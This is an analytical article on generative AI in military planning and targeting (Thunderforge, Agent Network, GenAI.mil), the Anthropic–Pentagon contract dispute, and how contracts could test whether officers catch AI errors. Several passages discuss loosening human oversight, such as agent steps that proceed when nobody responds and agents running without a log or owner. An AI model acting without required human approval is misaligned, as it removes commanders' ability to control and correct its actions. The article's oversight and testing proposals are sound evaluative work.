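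| Question | Thunderforge | Agent Network | GenAI.mil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks does the model hold? | Summarising, drafting plans and orders, wargaming, criticising plans | Scanning intelligence and operational systems, producing options | Unclassified office work |
| How does it present output? | Drafts and comparisons; layout undisclosed | "Clearly presented options"; number and ranking undisclosed | Conversation and documents |
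| Does it show confidence? | "Confidence-bound" plans; meaning undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Who approves? | Staff officers review, commanders decide | Commanders | Whoever uses the text |
| What testing did the buyer require? | Undisclosed | "Rigorous testing", unspecified | A security authorisation; accuracy tests undisclosed |
| What results are public? | A supplier's figure of 36% less time | None | None on the quality of advice |

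### Thunderforge

The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, awarded Scale AI a prototype contract for planning software in March 2025. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*, the military wanted the software to summarise large volumes of information, draft plans and operation orders, wargame courses of action and compare their advantages, disadvantages and risks. The announcements did not give the price, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans*. The article suggests that the language models will mainly extract details from reports and write drafts for staff officers to review.

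Thunderforge can also critique plans. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, which quotes IEEE Spectrum, describes agents that look for weaknesses human planners have missed. If Thunderforge also drafted the plan, these agents may repeat the draft's mistakes.

Thunderforge's status is unclear. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported that the Indo-Pacific Command would use it in the annual Pacific Sentry exercise, and the command tried some functions in a tabletop exercise that June. Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (January 2026) reported that testing was under way at both commands. By October, a trade-press summary called the technology "deployed" at both, but that word could also describe a prototype still being tested. No public source establishes that either command has used it for a real plan.

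According to Scale AI's paper, Thunderforge concentrates on steps that need expertise and judgment, such as developing courses of action, rather than on speeding up paperwork. A planner types a request in plain language, and agents run the military's existing simulators, read the results and start further runs with different variables. Previously, only specialists could operate these simulators, and staffs often skipped the modelling in a crisis. Direct access would let planners test their assumptions quickly. But the specialists also know what each simulator leaves out, and planners who no longer need their help to run it may not think to ask them about its limitations.

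The paper promises "validated, confidence-bound" courses of action without explaining what the bounds cover. Suppose Thunderforge simulated the plan to block the bridge 1,000 times and the plan succeeded 800 times. The sampling error is about 2.5 percentage points either way, so a display could honestly show 80% with narrow bounds. But if every run assumed that the ford was closed, the figure applies only if it is. Taking the earlier record, in which 31 of 50 such statements were still true, and assuming that the plan works only 20% of the time when the ford is open, the chance of success is

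0.62 × 0.80 + 0.38 × 0.20 = 0.57

Running the simulation a million times would make the bounds around 80% even narrower without bringing the estimate any closer to 57%.

Scale AI's language about human control has also changed. Its 2025 announcement described workflows "always under human oversight". A later statement calls manual review of every data packet a "fatal bottleneck" and would move commanders from "in the loop" to "on the loop", which the January paper explains as choosing among higher-level courses of action instead of approving every action. For those commanders, the system would be advisory for the overall plan but possibly directive for the steps within it, which could go ahead when nobody responds. Both arrangements count as human oversight, so a buyer would need to specify which steps must wait for approval.

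### Where "36% faster" comes from

The only performance figure for Thunderforge appears in an advertisement. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page for an e-book, promises a 36% cut in "strategic and operational planning time". *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a Breaking Defense item about the same e-book, gives the best indication of the method. It says a leading defence research organisation found that planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups.

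Control groups make the claim more credible than a before-and-after comparison would. But mission analysis is only one step in planning. If it takes 30% of the total time and the other steps stay the same, cutting the time spent on it by 36% shortens planning by about 11%. If "36% faster" means the teams worked at 1.36 times the speed, they saved only 26% of the time on that step, and about 8% overall.

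Neither account gives the research organisation's name, the number of teams, what they planned, or who scored the output. Average quality could also be equal even if some of the output contained serious errors. The figure is therefore a supplier's claim about one step, though the advertisement applies it to planning as a whole.

A small trial published in Small Wars Journal in April 2026 shows how much reported time savings depend on which tasks are counted. A human staff took about five hours to complete mission analysis, while a team using AI agents took two, one to set up the agents and one to generate the products. That is a saving of 60%, but it leaves out the time needed to check the products. If checking took another two hours, the saving would fall to 20%. The agents' problem and mission statements were clearer, more concise and closer to doctrine than the staff's, but a clear mission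 statement can still be based on outdated information.

### Agent Network and the January strategy

Agent Network covers more of the decision than Thunderforge. The Department of War (2026) listed it among seven priority projects in its AI strategy of 9 January and described its scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The first tools came in late June. The Pacific, Southern and European commands were partners, and Palantir and Lumbra, a smaller software firm, were suppliers. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options "within seconds". MeriTalk reports that the tasks include operational planning and "predictive targeting".

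The announcement says that the network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders make every decision. Its role is therefore formally advisory, but a commander cannot approve or reject an option that the agents never produce. The department promises testing and operational evaluation without saying what it will measure. It also does not say whether the options include waiting, or whether the display shows evidence against a target.

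When software offers options in seconds, that is the time it takes to produce them, not the time a commander has to judge them. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* blurs this distinction by stating the goal of a related project as human decisions "at machine speed". Software can shorten the work before a decision, but if the decision itself takes seconds, the person has probably not checked anything.

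Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* reports doubts, including one from Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. He argues that a language model performs a limited amount of computation for each token it writes, so it must go wrong on tasks that need more computation than its tokens allow. This is a real limit on a single short answer, but weaker evidence about agents, which can write more and pass calculations to ordinary software.

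The other doubt is about control. Illia Pashkov, an AI company founder who accepts that agents are fast, worries about a confident agent "running without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call". A defence official outside the programme told Defense One that it would be nearly impossible to govern all the agents people are now building. If so, the military can't rely on officials to supervise each agent and needs software that restricts every agent's permissions by default.

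The January strategy rewards speed above all. Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and created a board that can waive requirements not set by law. Project leaders report monthly on how quickly they deploy software. Future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and on its "mission impact".

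Slow approval does have drawbacks. One official told a reporter in September that they could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. That is an anecdote, but an office with poor tools also makes mistakes. Usage is a flawed measure because it rises when officers rely on a system too much as well as when they rely on it appropriately. "Mission impact" could correct for this if the Pentagon counts harmful errors, but the strategy leaves the definition to the Pentagon's AI office.

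### Office assistance and operational planning

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI portal, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the portal added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August. The ChatGPT version supports unclassified, document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, such as filling in travel forms.

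"Planning" here covers anything from a training calendar to an evacuation. The models' authorisation concerns which data the service may hold, namely sensitive but unclassified information. It excludes secret intelligence, but it does not determine whether an officer may ask which of two routes a convoy should take. Under the strategy, GenAI.mil is also meant to reach all classification levels, at which point secrecy rules would no longer separate office assistance from operational advice.

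Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an official who refuses to see any product that staff have not run through AI at least once. The official wants people to learn a new skill, and the rule is sensible for routine letters. But the habit could carry over to a planning staff even if the data did not. A model would then have influenced every assessment that reached the commander, who would have no independent view to compare with the model's advice.

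A headquarters could choose which system handles a request by the request's purpose instead of its classification. A request would count as operational if its answer could change where a unit goes, what it attacks or what a commander believes about the enemy. Operational requests would go to a system that logs its sources and has passed tests for that task. The chatbot could still handle travel forms.

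### NATO, Britain and China

NATO's communications agency finished buying the alliance's own version of Maven from Palantir in March 2025, about six months after setting out the requirement. It is for the headquarters that runs NATO's operations. Britain committed more than £1 billion that year to a "digital targeting web" linking sensors, decision-makers and weapons, and announced a partnership with Palantir that covers planning and targeting. The announcements include the purpose and the supplier, but not how the software words its recommendations or how often officers reject them.

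Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (2026), a July paper aimed at European governments, says that few of those governments' many experiments with language models have led to operational systems. It attributes this to the use of models that only respond to prompts, and recommends agents, which Scale AI sells. The paper is more useful on the risks. Besides wrong answers, it warns of "wrong influence", meaning recommendations that cut deliberation short or redirect attention.

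The paper proposes that allies adjust each agent's authority to the mission, from assisting, to recommending, to coordinating non-lethal actions. In NATO air policing over the Baltic, agents would only recommend, because several countries' laws apply and commanders need consensus. In a purely British counter-terrorism operation, agents could have more authority because there is a single chain of command. A single chain of command makes it clearer who is responsible, but an agent's authority should also depend on how accurate it is and how easily people can notice its errors, and a single chain of command improves neither.

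The same paper calls American agent systems "already proven" in pilots. In a separate paper on wargaming, Scale AI concedes that American pilots have produced "too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine or procurement. European buyers should give more weight to the second statement, because it runs against the company's commercial interest.

Scale AI also describes China as racing to build AI "command brains", but the documented evidence is narrower. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at institutions including the Chinese military's main research academy had adapted Meta's Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for intelligence and operational questions. The researchers did not say whether it had entered service. In October 2025, Reuters found that Chinese military tenders named DeepSeek models. Research papers and tenders show what the Chinese armed forces want to try,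 but not which recommendations commanders receive or whether they follow them.

### How a supplier can limit a model's role

A supplier can restrict a model by forbidding certain uses in the contract or by training the model to refuse them. A contract term is easier for the buyer to read but harder to enforce on a classified network, where the supplier may not see the requests. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about contract terms that forbid certain uses.

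Military systems already included Anthropic's Claude when negotiations between the company and the Pentagon broke down early in 2026. Anthropic wanted terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon replied that defence software must be available for "all lawful purposes". Around the end of February, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove the company's products from national security systems.

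Buyers and suppliers both have serious arguments. Elected governments answer for how they use force, and a commander should not discover during an operation that a supplier reads an ambiguous contract term differently. But a supplier may know better than the buyer where its product fails. An unreliable use can still be lawful, because the law of armed conflict does not specify how accurate a model must be before an army relies on it.

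Neither restriction would have kept Claude out of an advisory role. The Pentagon used Claude through Maven during the war against Iran, and a model that recommends a target for a person to approve is not a fully autonomous weapon. The disputed weapons term applied only to systems that do more than direct people, so it did not limit how much the model could influence a decision that a person formally makes.

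The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled one designation "illegal and baseless" (quoted by Vincent). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that on 13 October the company sought a rehearing. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

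The majority's concern applies to any supplier that can alter a model after delivery. The January strategy increases that risk by making the ability to deploy new models within 30 days of public release a main purchasing criterion. Replacing one supplier with three protects the Pentagon if one withdraws, but an update could still change a model's advice. To prevent this, the government would have to hold a fixed version of each model and decide for itself when to replace it.

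The Pentagon has already replaced the model in Maven, its most widely used system. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September that about 90% of classified work had moved away from Anthropic and that Maven had moved months earlier. Maven had more than 100,000 users by then (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Michael said that users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model and found Grok far faster than both. People often like explanations that mislead them, so users' preference doesn't show that they catch errors as well as before, and neither does the model's speed. The Pentagon has published no comparison of how well users catch errors with the old and new models.

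The strategy also required officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services by early July. Suppliers who accept it can no longer rule out lawful roles, which leaves that decision to the buyer. The Pentagon can still limit a model to summaries or demand evidence before giving it a larger role.

### What a contract would need to measure

If a contract requires only human approval, an officer can satisfy it by clicking "approve" without reading. To find out how people rely on a system, the buyer would need a contract that specifies measurements of its users as well as of the model.

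Testers would learn the most from a trial that mixes planted errors with surprising but sound advice, while a second group does the same work without the system. To show with 95% confidence that staff follow wrong advice less than 10% of the time, testers need 29 planted errors if staff catch them all, 46 if they miss one and 61 if they miss two. Each error should be different, and the errors should be spread across several staffs, because testers learn little about other mistakes when 20 officers miss the same one.

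In daily use, the system should log overrides, when people reject or change its advice, and reviewers should audit a random sample of rejected and accepted recommendations to see which were right. Scale AI's European paper recommends using officers' overrides to improve its models. Without an audit, that could make the models worse, because a model trained on officers' rejections of true but unwelcome warnings will learn to leave such warnings out.

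The contract should also require reporting of the full distribution of review times, because an average can make rushed reviews look careful. If reviewers spend 20 seconds on each of 90 targets and 47 minutes on each of ten others, the average is five minutes but the median is 20 seconds.

Calibration should be recorded separately for each task. Suppose a planner labels all its statements "80%". Half are summaries, which are right 95% of the time, and half are travel times, which are right 65% of the time. Overall, 80% are right, so the planner looks perfectly calibrated, although its label is wrong for both tasks. Measuring an accuracy near 80% to within five percentage points takes about 250 checked statements. A staff that checks five statements a day would need 50 days for each task, and the supplier may have replaced the model by then.

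Frequent updates call for a bank of test cases that the supplier has never seen. Testers could run the old and new models on every case overnight and compare their accuracy, calibration and wording. They would repeat the trial with people if the new model made different kinds of error or sounded more certain, because people can find a better model harder to correct.

The Pentagon's published requirements cover the model better than its users. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) describes the main requirements, including DoDM 5000.101, a 2024 manual for testing systems that contain AI.

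| Measurement | What a contract would specify | Closest requirement that Courtney describes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-advice trials | Planted errors, surprising truths and an unaided group | Operational testing, without a joint standard for sufficient evidence |
| Overrides | Separate rates for right and wrong advice | None |
| Time per review | The full spread, with the sources opened | None; the January strategy tracks deployment speed and cycle time |
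| Calibration by task | A record of stated confidence and outcomes | Government test data independent of the contractor's training data |
| Retesting after updates | The same cases on both versions before the switch | A process to detect and respond to changes in performance |

A contract could usefully build on independent test data and monitoring after deployment. But each service decides how much evidence it requires, and none has to accept another's results. Security approval for new software also usually takes three to six months, which is too long for a 30-day update. Officials under pressure will be tempted to shorten the testing as well as the paperwork.

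Courtney proposes matching scrutiny to risk. Chatbots and document summaries would go through an automated check within 72 hours, intelligence and logistics aids would get a 15-day review, and targeting systems would undergo full testing. This would spare officers from spending weeks reviewing a tool for travel forms. However, the scheme could put a summariser of patrol reports in the lowest tier, even though every later step may repeat its omissions. The tier should depend on which decisions the output informs. If targeting officers rely on the summaries, testers should examine the summariser as part of the targeting system.

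Someone other than the supplier also has to run the tests. Scale AI itself recommends building up capacity for third-party testing. The contract would need to give those testers access to the logs and the exact version in use, and let them publish at least the method, the number of trials and the error rates. Publishing how many planted errors staff caught would not spoil the next test, as long as the errors themselves stayed secret.
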